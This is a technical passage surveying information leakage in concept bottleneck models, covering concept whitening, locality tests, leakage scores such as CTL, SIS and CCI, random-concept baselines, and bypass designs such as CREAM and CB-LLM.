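An obvious remedy for units that mix concepts is to train them to be uncorrelated. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this by replacing one of an image network's normalisation layers with a new module. The module first whitens the activations, shifting and mixing them so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation $Q$, because their covariance matrix is the identity $I$ and $Q^{T}IQ = I$. Chen and colleagues are therefore free to choose the rotation that gives example images of each concept the highest average value on that concept's axis.

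Whitening reduces accuracy very little. On a dataset of photographed scenes, four standard networks stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy after one extra pass through the training data. The average cosine similarity between representations of images showing different concepts was about 0.74 in a standard network and 0.05 with whitening (1 would mean that they pointed the same way).

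Mahinpei and colleagues tested the method on the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned two axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so they studied a run that aligned both and passed all the purity checks of Chen and colleagues. They then trained a small network to identify each concept from a single axis, and it was more than 95% accurate for all three concepts, whichever axis it received.

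One reason for this is that correlation only measures straight-line relationships. If $u$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $v = u^2$, the two are uncorrelated, yet $u$ determines $v$ completely. The other reason is that an "axis" in an image network is a grid of numbers, one for each location in the image. The purity checks reduce this grid to one summary number, but later layers may have access to all of it.

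The second reason applies less to the network that Mahinpei and colleagues used. Its final layer receives only one average per axis, so it couldn't have used most of what their test network found in the grids. The 95% figure shows that the information was present, which would matter most if an earlier layer were whitened, because many later layers could use it. The final layer's weights were still misleading, at 0.874 for "is a 1" and 0.056 for "is a 2", although the two concepts matter equally for the task.

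### Units that respond to the wrong part of the image

A unit can match its label while responding to something other than the labelled concept. When Chen and colleagues whitened an early layer, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed something white or grey on a blue background. The issue is locality, or whether a concept's value depends on the part of the image where the concept is.

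Margeloiu and colleagues applied saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output, to bird photographs for which both the joint and the independent model had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps, including some in which the bird's eye mattered a great deal for unrelated concepts. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) scores models by checking whether the image region attributed to a concept matches the annotated body part. For ordinary bottlenecks, however, it has to find that region with attribution methods of the same general kind, whose reliability Margeloiu and colleagues doubted.

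Changing the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) generated pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several locations. They chose each shape independently, so the shape at one location doesn't predict the shape at another. All their models learned the concepts and the task perfectly. They then searched for the change *outside* a concept's region that most altered the model's predicted probability for that concept. The average shift was at least 0.4, and more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks.

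Those changes were designed to fool the network, and plain masking gave a much milder result. In a seven-layer model, blacking out a shape changed that shape's concept values by 0.500 on average, while blacking out a different shape changed them by only 0.052. So the model mostly relied on the right region in fairly ordinary pictures.

The same comparison on the bird photographs gave 0.113 for the relevant body part and 0.107 for an irrelevant one. Covering the tail hardly affected the prediction of its colour, presumably because the model can infer the colour from the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues prove that when concepts are strongly correlated, a unit can predict its concept accurately using only information about other concepts. The bird labels are an extreme case because all birds of a species have the same labels. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the units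 less sensitive to changes in other concepts.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tried to enforce locality through the architecture. Their network computes each concept value from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the value can be traced to an exact place in the image. But the patch was often in the wrong place. With species-level labels, the strongest patch was near the right spot for 80% of concepts about the bird's head but only 18% of those about its body. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines all the labels. When they trained on separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

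Small patches reduced the species information in the concept values. A linear classifier given only these values identified the species correctly 72% of the time when they came from an ordinary network and 43% when they came from patches. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may have altered more than the area it covers. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%.

They also tested a concept embedding model, which passes a whole vector per concept to the head. Blurring the relevant body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, so someone reading the concept list would have seen almost no reason for the change.

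### Whether yes-or-no concepts can leak

Lockhart and colleagues write that rounding concept values prevents leakage completely. This fits the view of Parisini and colleagues but seems to conflict with the results of Mahinpei and colleagues for meaningless yes-or-no concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they split the space of possible images in two at random and labelled each image by the side it fell on. They then trained heads to tell odd digits from even ones.

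| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard labels | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The two positions are compatible, because they concern different quantities. If $C$ is the set of true labels and $\hat{C}$ the set of values that the head receives, the information available about the answer $Y$ splits into two parts:

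$$I(Y; C, \hat{C}) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C)$$

The last term is the leakage measure of Makonnen and colleagues, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses essentially the same one. This term is zero if the head receives the labels themselves. The first term is what the labels jointly reveal, which rounding does not reduce. With 100 random concepts, the labels alone raised accuracy from chance (50%) to 78.3%, and the soft values added another 14 points.

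The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also includes information from irrelevant hard concepts. This matters because a model can be leak-free in the narrow sense while its concepts explain very little. Saralajew and colleagues point out that with species-level labels, a bird's list of attributes can act as a key to a lookup table. A head that uses the list this way identifies the species correctly without relying on any attribute as a birdwatcher would.

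### How far the toy results carry over

Mahinpei and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases. Few people would build a classifier whose concepts never occur in the data, or leave out exactly one of three equally important concepts. Their experiments show that leakage happens and why, but the 19 points above chance in the parity test don't measure how large the effect would be in a model for knee x-rays.

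Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of robots whose type depends on features such as whether their feet are pointed or flat. There are ten kinds of foot, but the training pictures and the concept list included only the same six. With every listed concept corrected by hand, a standard bottleneck correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. When the list had a general concept for foot shape instead, the figures were 93% and 91%.

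The vectors in a concept embedding model did contain the missing foot shape, so the model could in principle have made up for the gap. A classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the shape 99% of the time. But classifiers trained on robots with familiar feet recovered it for the unfamiliar ones only 30% to 90% of the time, so a head that had learned from familiar robots couldn't make much use of the information. Finding hidden information in a network is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses it than the majority task gives, because there the model couldn't have reached its score without the information.

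Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to transfer to real tasks that share its mechanism, but warn that accuracies on simplified tasks may be too optimistic. By that standard, the parity result should transfer widely, because any soft concept value can reflect distance from a boundary. How many correct answers depend on that distance will vary with the data, the concept list and the training method.

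## Leakage scores on standard benchmarks

Nobody can work out the best accuracy that the true concepts allow for photographs of birds, but researchers have the concept labels, so they can compare the information in a label with the information in the unit trained to match it.

### Comparing a unit with its label

Parisini and colleagues turned task leakage and inter-concept leakage into two scores, which Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, also use. The first step is to subtract the information in the true labels from the information in the computed values. This gives one excess for the answer and one for each pair of concepts:

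$$T_i = I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y), \qquad S_{ij} = I(\hat{C}_i;\hat{C}_j) - I(C_i;C_j)$$

The scores count a negative excess as zero and put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max(0,\,T_i)}{H(Y)}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\,S_{ij})}{\sqrt{H(\hat{C}_i)\,H(\hat{C}_j)}}$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage and ICL for interconcept leakage. $H$ is entropy, the total uncertainty about a quantity. Dividing by $H$ makes scores comparable across datasets with different numbers of classes. For the code that hides the species in "black wings", the CTL score is 6.6/7.6, or 0.87.

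The hard part is estimating $I(\hat{C}_i;Y)$ from a limited number of examples. One option is to sort a unit's values into bins and count. Moreau and colleagues needed an estimate they could use in training, so they placed a small bell curve at each observed value and added the curves up. This gives a smooth estimate $\hat{p}$ of how common each value is, overall and within each class. The estimated information is then

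$$\hat{I}(\hat{C}_i;Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{\hat{p}(\hat{c}_n \mid y_n)}{\hat{p}(\hat{c}_n)}$$

where $\hat{c}_n$ is the unit's value for example $n$ and $y_n$ is that example's class. If a value is much more common in its own class than overall, it gives the class away and the logarithm is large.

These estimates can be wrong. Moreau and colleagues report a task leakage of 0.028 for an independently trained classifier of news texts, and 0.922 for the same design on a larger network with almost the same concept error. Neither encoder was trained on the answer, so a bad estimate or a misprint seems a more likely explanation for the higher score than units that encode nearly the whole answer. Cutting estimates off at zero also biases them slightly upward, because it removes negative errors and keeps positive ones.

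Makonnen and colleagues describe an older score, impurity, which measures only the excess information that units carry about other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. It then trains two linear classifiers on the first few concepts, one on true labels and one on the model's values, and takes the difference in their F1 scores. If the model's value for "young" helps to identify men but the true label doesn't, the unit must contain something besides age. Because each classifier uses several concepts together, this test can detect some information that no single unit reveals.

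Parisini and colleagues report that their scores predict how a model responds to corrected concepts more reliably than earlier measures do. Moreau and colleagues found a weaker relationship between leakage and this response on news articles with photographs. The model with the lowest task leakage (0.005) was the only one that kept improving as they corrected more concepts. A model that scored 0.377 got worse, but one that scored 0.388 hardly changed, which they attribute to its large concept errors. A leakage score therefore predicts behaviour best alongside a measure of concept accuracy.

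### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues attribute leakage to missing concepts, weak concept supervision, an unsuitable task head, and concept values that can hold too much information. Results from other benchmarks give some support for each of these causes.

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested the effect of missing concepts by keeping only 45 of the 112 bird attributes. The leakage they measured fell as they put groups of attributes back. The missing attributes also made the explanations worse. With sequential training, a head that expresses its decisions as logical rules named the species correctly 65% of the time. But the rules agreed with the model's own predictions only 47% of the time, because they lacked some of the concepts needed and some birds satisfied the rules for several species.

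The same experiments show the effect of weak supervision. Ragkousis and Parbhoo described handwritten digits by measurements such as length, thickness and slant, each recorded only as small, medium or large. With hard concepts, the rule-based head identified 46.3% of digits. Under joint training, the result depended on the weight $\lambda$ of the concept loss:

| Concept weight | Digits identified | Concept accuracy |
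|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| 100 | 56.1% | 90.6% |

With a low weight, the model identified the digits almost perfectly, even though the measurements were too coarse to identify half of them. On the birds, raising the weight from 0.1 to 100 lowered species accuracy from 72.3% to 64.1% but raised concept accuracy by less than one point, so the difference would have been hard to detect from concept accuracy.

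The evidence about the head is harder to interpret. Moreau and colleagues replaced a linear head with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which passes each concept value through its own learned curve before adding the results. Task leakage on the news data fell by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, and accuracy stayed at about 98%. In the same set of experiments, adding a leakage penalty cut the score by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075.

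These figures look like averages over a two-by-two design, because 0.208 and 0.145 have the same mean as 0.279 and 0.075. If so, and if the 0.005 reported for the finished model comes from the same runs, the scores for the other three combinations can be found by subtraction. The flexible head would have greatly reduced leakage with the penalty (0.005, against 0.145 for a linear head) but not without it (0.29 against 0.27). That would fit the idea that a simple head creates pressure to leak, but it would also mean that a flexible head isn't enough on its own to reduce leakage.

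The layer would help less in an ordinary bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts, because a curve evaluated only at 0 and 1 is no more flexible than a straight line. A sum of such curves still can't compute the exclusive or of two concepts. Moreau and colleagues used graded concept labels, where curves make a difference.

### Inside concept embedding models

Concept embedding models give the fullest example of concept values that can hold too much. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, $v_i^+(x)$ for "present" and $v_i^-(x)$ for "absent", and a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture

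$$v_i = p_i\,v_i^+(x) + (1-p_i)\,v_i^-(x)$$

A reader sees only $p_i$. If somebody corrects "black wings" to yes, $p_i$ becomes 1. In an ordinary bottleneck, the head would then receive the same number for every black-winged bird. Here it receives $v_i^+(x)$, which the network computed from the photograph and which can still encode the shape of the beak or the colour of the background. Even after somebody corrects every concept, the head receives vectors that differ between photographs.

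Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in these models under every training setting they tried. Random interventions during training replace some of the probabilities with true labels. This encourages the head to respond to $p_i$ but doesn't stop the vectors from carrying other information.

That information is hard to measure exactly. With ten bins per number, a single unit needs ten bins, but a vector of 16 numbers needs $10^{16}$. The bird dataset has only 11,788 photographs, so nearly every bin would be empty. Smooth density estimates have too little data for the same reason. Researchers can instead train a classifier to recover some property from the vectors, as Skirzyński and colleagues did for the robots' feet. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the vectors contain at least that much information. A failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since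 another classifier might have succeeded.

### Training against the score

Moreau and colleagues added their leakage estimate to the training loss as

$$L_{\text{leak}} = \frac{\hat{T}_i^{\,2}}{H(Y)^2}$$

Here $\hat{T}_i$ estimates the excess $T_i$. Squaring it penalises a unit for carrying either more or less information about the answer than its label does. The penalty increased gradually so that the units could first learn their concepts. Early in training, the "athletic performance" unit took clearly different values for articles about food, music and technology, though nothing about athletics distinguishes those topics. By the end, the distributions of its values for the three topics were nearly the same.

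The finished model, with both the penalty and the flexible head, was compared with three other designs. Two of these are Label-Free CBM, which uses concept scores from CLIP, and CT-CBM, which trains with a bypass that is removed afterwards. The results below are for the smaller of two networks, on four categories of news and on photographs of 15 bird species, with a written description of each photograph.

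| Model | News accuracy | News task leakage | Bird accuracy | Bird task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| Label-Free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| Penalty and flexible head | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

The news results are impressive, but the task was easy. The independent model's head learned only from concept labels and still reached 97.3%, so the concepts were nearly sufficient for the task and the penalty had little useful information to remove.

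The bird benchmark is a better test. The penalised model was 13 points more accurate than the independent one, although their leakage scores were almost equal. The penalised model's flexible head may have made better use of the concepts. But the penalty acts on one unit at a time, so training could also have moved information into combinations of units, where neither the penalty nor the score would detect it. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. With the larger network, the penalised model's leakage score on the bird benchmark was 0.045, higher than the independent model's 0.025.

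The independent models scored above zero even though their heads never learned to use the leaked information, so a positive score doesn't show that a model's answer depends on it.

The leakage score also depends on the reference labels. For the news data, a language model proposed 195 concepts, and software labelled each article by how similar its text and image were to each concept's name. These labels can contain traces of the article's category. The score counts those traces as part of the concept, so low leakage relative to these labels doesn't mean that "athletic performance" measures only athletic performance.

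### Random concepts

Concept values can support accurate answers even when they mean nothing. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, analysed a layer of $k$ random concepts, each a sum of a network's $d$ activations with randomly chosen weights. Let $w$ be the weights of any linear classifier that reads the activations directly. They proved that a linear head on the random concepts can imitate that classifier with an expected squared error of at most

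$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k<d$$

and no error at all for $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. With 512 activations, 384 random concepts already reduce the bound to a quarter of its starting value. With 512, the concepts determine the activations completely, just as enough CLIP phrases determine an image's vector.

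*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the activations vary in only $m$ of the $d$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. Post-hoc models freeze a trained network and add a layer that converts its activations into concept values. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, models with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones. The same was true on the birds and two other datasets. High accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that such a model's concepts mean what their names suggest.

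Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts the head can combine. They measure this by the "number of effective concepts", which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. At a limit of five, the head can no longer reconstruct the activations from hundreds of arbitrary values, so the choice of concepts matters more. Their model, VLG-CBM, beat earlier methods at this limit by 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points across five benchmarks. It gets its labels from an object detector, which searches each training image for concepts a language model suggested.

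The limit also affects another leakage test, which removes the most important concepts and measures how quickly accuracy falls. If a class depends on only five concepts, removing those five leaves nothing to predict from. Neither test rules out a single soft unit that encodes far more information than its name describes. However, training the concept layer before the head, as VLG-CBM does, removes the training pressure to create such a unit.

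Limiting the number of concepts doesn't make them correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on generated pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, which together define 36 classes. They trained concept layers on labels from different sources and attached two heads to each. One head learned to predict the class from the layer's outputs. The other used the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the concept values were right.

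| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Answers, trained head | Answers, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP similarity scores | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Object detector, as in VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of these failures was visible with the trained heads. Random noise did little harm because the errors averaged out, whereas the detector made consistent mistakes that the concept layer learned to reproduce. With the correct rule, the VLG-CBM layer scored close to chance, which is about 3%. The test was harsh because the detector was trained on natural photographs and these pictures showed geometric shapes on a white background. The result is therefore weak evidence about how VLG-CBM handles birds.

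Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the task's own data, which is a narrower standard than accounting for the model's answers. They argue that a layer can be unfaithful without leakage, and that leakage can occur with a faithful layer. The first claim is true, since a unit can be wrong in ways that reveal nothing extra about the answer. But their evidence for it is weak, because the leakage score they use, NICC, is zero by definition for a head that applies the correct rule.

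For the second claim, they point to the layer with perfect concept accuracy, whose trained head had a NICC score of 0.56. Layers with less accurate concepts scored lower, between 0.41 and 0.49. But the measure of Makonnen and colleagues was between 0.004 and 0.005 for all of these layers. Shape, colour and texture completely determine the class in these pictures, so no further information about the class could leak. A head can still respond to irrelevant variation in the concept values, and whether that counts as leakage depends on the definition.

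### Hard values and their cost

A more direct remedy is to pass less information to the label predictor, for example by rounding the concept predictions. Almudévar and colleagues describe rounding as an ad hoc information bottleneck, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that hard models usually perform worse than soft ones. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), attribute this gap to an insufficient concept set and an encoder that is not expressive enough. They address the first problem with a bypass and the second with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts each concept using the earlier predictions.

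Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show an all-black bird or an all-red one. An encoder that treats the concepts separately gives "black wings" and "black tail" a probability of 50% each. If it draws a yes or no for each independently, half of the results have wings and tail of different colours, which may match no species. An autoregressive encoder draws the wing colour first and then draws the tail colour based on it, so the head still receives only zeros and ones, but in plausible combinations.

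The encoder is slow because it has to process the concepts in sequence, and when somebody corrects one, it needs a sampling procedure to update the others. Makonnen and colleagues mention a later design that avoids the slow sequence by modeling all the concepts jointly. The encoder also can't replace missing concepts, which is why the autoregressive models of Almudévar and colleagues did so badly on synthetic images.

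To measure leakage, Ragkousis and Parbhoo first train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no concept labels. Each path ends in a group of examples that the tree can't usefully divide further. For each group, they train a small extra tree that may use the probabilities of the concepts already on that path. The minimum group size stays the same, so a further split should be possible only because the probabilities contain information that the labels don't. Their leakage score is the resulting drop in uncertainty about the answer, in bits.

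| Model with a decision tree as head | Digits | Birds (45 concepts) | Survival in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard values | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Soft values only at the ends of paths | 49.6% | 47.4% | 82.1% |
| Soft values throughout (sequential) | 48.4% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

On the bird dataset, the mixed model lost most of the benefit of soft values, but a user can see which of its decisions depend on leaked information. For instance, the hard tree couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, and the extra tree separated them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A birdwatcher can make sense of that split because red-headed woodpeckers are more likely to have a solid breast.

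Joint training produces splits that are much more informative and much harder to interpret. In a smaller experiment with the digits 6, 8 and 9, the hard tree correctly classified 45% of the examples on one path. Using probabilities from a separately trained encoder raised this to 58%, with 0.23 bits of leakage. Using probabilities from a jointly trained encoder raised it to 81%, with 0.97 bits of leakage, but these probabilities no longer reflected the encoder's confidence that a digit was long or wide.

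## Models with a bypass: how much of the prediction goes around the concepts

A bypass can recover the accuracy that a model loses to an incomplete concept set. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on small pictures of clothing in ten equally common classes. Their list has eight concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept labels, and so do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Each of the other four classes has its own combination. A head that receives the true concept labels therefore sees six combinations and can get at most one class right for each, which limits its accuracy to 60%.

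| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head with true concept labels | 60.0% |
| Autoregressive bottleneck, hard values | 52.3% |
| Soft bottleneck, no bypass | 91.2% |
| Soft bottleneck with bypass | 91.0% |
| CREAM, no bypass | 57.1% |
| CREAM with bypass | 92.4% |
| Ordinary network | 92.7% |

The soft bottleneck already scored 31 points above what its labels allow, so its soft values must have carried the information missing from the labels. A bypass therefore added nothing. A bypass did help CREAM, the design Kalampalikis and colleagues propose, which connects each class only to the concepts a person has linked to it. For example, the score for "T-shirt" depends on "tops" and no other concept. Without a bypass, this restriction kept CREAM below 60%.

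Leakage is still possible with this structure, although Kalampalikis and colleagues say it prevents leakage by design. T-shirt, pullover and shirt all depend on the same soft number, and a linear head can separate several classes by the exact value of one number, as the species code in "black wings" showed. Training evidently didn't find such a code here.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra describe many bypass designs as versions of one model. If $c$ stands for the concept values and $z$ for whatever the bypass carries, the probability of an answer $y$ for an input $x$ is

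$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\,p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid c,z)$$

The network computes $c$ and $z$ separately from the input, and the head combines them. The sum accounts for any uncertainty about their values. In some designs $z$ is a vector, while in others it selects a logical rule that the head applies to the concepts.

Debot and Marra call this the default mode. In bottleneck mode, they replace $p(z \mid x)$ with $p(z)$, which is the same for every input, so the head can distinguish inputs only by their concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer.

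Suppose a model predicts whether a face is young from one concept, "grey hair" ($c$), and one bypass number, $z$. Its score is $1 - 2c + z$, and its output is "young" if the score is above zero. The average of $z$ over the five photographs below is zero, so bottleneck mode sets $z = 0$.

| Photo | Grey hair | $z$ | Default score | Default answer | Bottleneck score | Bottleneck answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
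| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Young | 1 | Young |
| B | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Not young | 1 | Young |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Not young | −1 | Not young |
| D | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Young | −1 | Not young |
| E | 1 | −1 | −2 | Not young | −1 | Not young |

The answers agree for three of the five photos, so the SIS is 60%. The bypass supplies half of the score for photo E, but removing it doesn't change the answer, so E counts as independent of the bypass.

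A model can also have a high SIS without using its concepts. For example, a model that ignores its concepts and calls 80% of faces young has an SIS of 80% if the fixed bypass value produces "young". The score is therefore most informative when a task has many possible answers or no answer dominates.

A score from a limited test set is only an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of an error of at least $\epsilon$ on $N$ independent test items is at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

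$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2N}}$$

which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 items. Debot and Marra's own example has a score of 60% on 1,000 items and gives the 95% interval as 58% to 62%. The inequality actually gives about 56% to 64%, and a margin of two points would take about 4,600 items.

### Models use a bypass they don't need

In their experiments, Debot and Marra rounded the concept values and prevented errors in the answer from changing the concept predictions. This blocked the usual routes for leakage, so information missing from the concepts had to reach the head mainly through the bypass.

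One dataset was CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with attributes such as "blond hair". The models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from the other attributes, which don't contain enough information for this. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values, as one would expect. But SIS values were also low on the digit-adding task, even for flexible heads that could have relied on the concepts alone.

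To discourage this, Debot and Marra add a penalty for disagreement between the two modes:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{concept}} + \beta\, D\big(p_{\text{default}},\, p_{\text{bottleneck}}\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With the penalty, the flexible models added digits accurately while hardly using the bypass. The task therefore didn't require them to use it, and their earlier reliance on it came from how they were trained. Linear heads do need the bypass for this task, so the penalty couldn't make them accurate without it.

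One model with learned logical rules should have been able to add the digits from concepts alone but failed to. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, its accuracy and SIS became nearly perfect, so the problem was in learning the rules.

On CelebA, penalising dependence between the concepts and the bypass generally reduced accuracy, but sometimes only slightly. The most accurate linear model scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unlabelled bypass units without the penalty, whereas the largest belonged to concepts such as "grey hair" with it. Weights are only a rough guide to a unit's influence, because a unit with large values can have a strong effect through a small weight.

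SIS values before and after the penalty are not fully comparable, because the bypass was replaced in different ways. For models without the penalty whose bypass is a vector, Debot and Marra replaced that vector with its average over the training data. Models with the penalty learned their own replacement during training. An average vector may be unlike anything the head has seen, so some answers could change for that reason alone. This probably makes the models without the penalty look somewhat more dependent on the bypass than they are.

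### Why an independent bypass can still decide the answer

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), by Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, proposes stopping the bypass from repeating information the concepts already contain. Debot and Marra reply that this helps, because concept information can no longer pass through the bypass in unreadable form, but that it doesn't limit how much the head uses the bypass for everything else.

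The clothing task shows why. Suppose the concepts are always right, and the bypass sends a number from 1 to 3 that says which of the three tops or three kinds of shoe is in the picture. For the other four classes, it sends a random number. The bypass is then independent of the concepts, and the model is always right. If we fix the number at 1, the answers stay the same for the four unambiguous classes (40% of pictures) and for a third of the rest (20%). The SIS is therefore 60%, and the bypass determines the answer for the other 40%.

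No perfectly accurate model could do better on this task. When the two modes agree and the default answer is right, the bottleneck answer is right too. A model with accuracy $A$ therefore satisfies

$$\text{SIS} \le 1 - (A - B)$$

where $B$ is its accuracy in bottleneck mode. If the concepts allow at most 60%, a model that is always right must change its answer for at least 40% of inputs when it loses the bypass. A penalty can remove unnecessary reliance on the bypass, but not the reliance that comes from missing concepts.

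Independence isn't necessary either, since the head may not use a bypass even when it is full of concept information. Enforcing independence can even reduce accuracy. In the model that uses its bypass to select a logical rule, the choice of rule has to depend on the input. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task and the bypass isn't allowed to contain any information about them, the choice becomes effectively random and accuracy drops sharply.

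A similar problem affects the completeness score of Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, which estimates how much of the available information about the answer the concepts contain:

$$\tau = \frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

Suppose the concepts determine the answer, but a linear head gives every concept a weight of zero and reads the answer from one bypass unit. The completeness score is 1, although the concepts contribute nothing to the model's predictions.

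Debot and Marra give a subtler example in which the explanation consists entirely of concepts. A network takes the input and outputs the rule "answer yes if all five concepts are true". All five are true, so the answer is yes. But the rules "answer yes if the first concept is true" and "always answer yes" would have given the same result. The reader can follow the rule but can't see why the network selected it, and that selection may have determined the answer.

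### Dropping the bypass during training

CREAM uses a simpler method. During training, it switches off the whole bypass with probability $p$, so the head must often predict from the concepts alone. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend setting $p$ to about 0.8.

They measure the result by Concept Channel Importance (CCI), which divides the credit for good predictions between the concepts and the bypass. Let $v(S)$ be how much the prediction error falls when the head receives the inputs $S$ instead of none. With concepts $C$ and bypass $Z$,

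$$\text{CCI} = \frac{v(C) + v(C,Z) - v(Z)}{2\,v(C,Z)}$$

The numerator is the sum of what the concepts contribute on their own and what they contribute when added to the bypass, and the 2 in the denominator averages these two contributions. A CCI of 1 means that all the credit goes to the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues consider a model acceptable above 0.5, where the concepts get more credit than the bypass.

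This standard is lenient. For an ideal model, the fall in error equals mutual information. In the clothing example with the numbers from 1 to 3, the concepts supply 2.37 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class, and the bypass supplies the other 0.95. The CCI is 0.71, well above the threshold, even though four answers in ten depend on the bypass. Narrowing ten classes down to three raises the CCI a lot without identifying which of the three is right.

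The real model, CREAM, behaved similarly. It had a CCI of 0.80 on the clothing task, but shuffling the bypass values between pictures lowered its accuracy by 35 points, so at least 35% of its answers changed. On the bird task, where the concept list is much more complete, the CCI was 0.96 and shuffling the bypass values lowered accuracy by only one point.

Dropout improves the model's answers without the bypass, but it doesn't penalise the model for using the bypass when it is available. This explains why CREAM still matched the ordinary network on the incomplete clothing task even when training dropped the bypass almost every time. It also fits Debot and Marra's results on CelebA, where dropout raised the SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, and their own penalty raised it further.

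More encouragingly, the outputs of CREAM's bypass were nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, and varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which they don't. The bypass therefore seems to have mostly filled the gaps in the concept list, as its designers intended.

### Language models with concept layers

Language models need a bypass even more than image classifiers do. Knowing that a text is about sports and has a formal tone barely narrows down its next word, which also depends on grammar, names and facts.

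*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) introduced CB-LLM, a design that places an unsupervised layer next to the concept layer. A linear classifier is trained to predict the concepts from the unsupervised layer's output, while that layer is trained to make the classifier fail. If the layer could still encode "sports", switching off the sports concept might have little effect on the text. The adversarial training is meant to make such steering work better.

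This is close to what Zabounidis and colleagues proposed, and it has the same limit. It removes concept information from the unsupervised layer but doesn't restrict how much that layer contributes to predicting the next word. A linear classifier can also miss concept information that remains in the layer.

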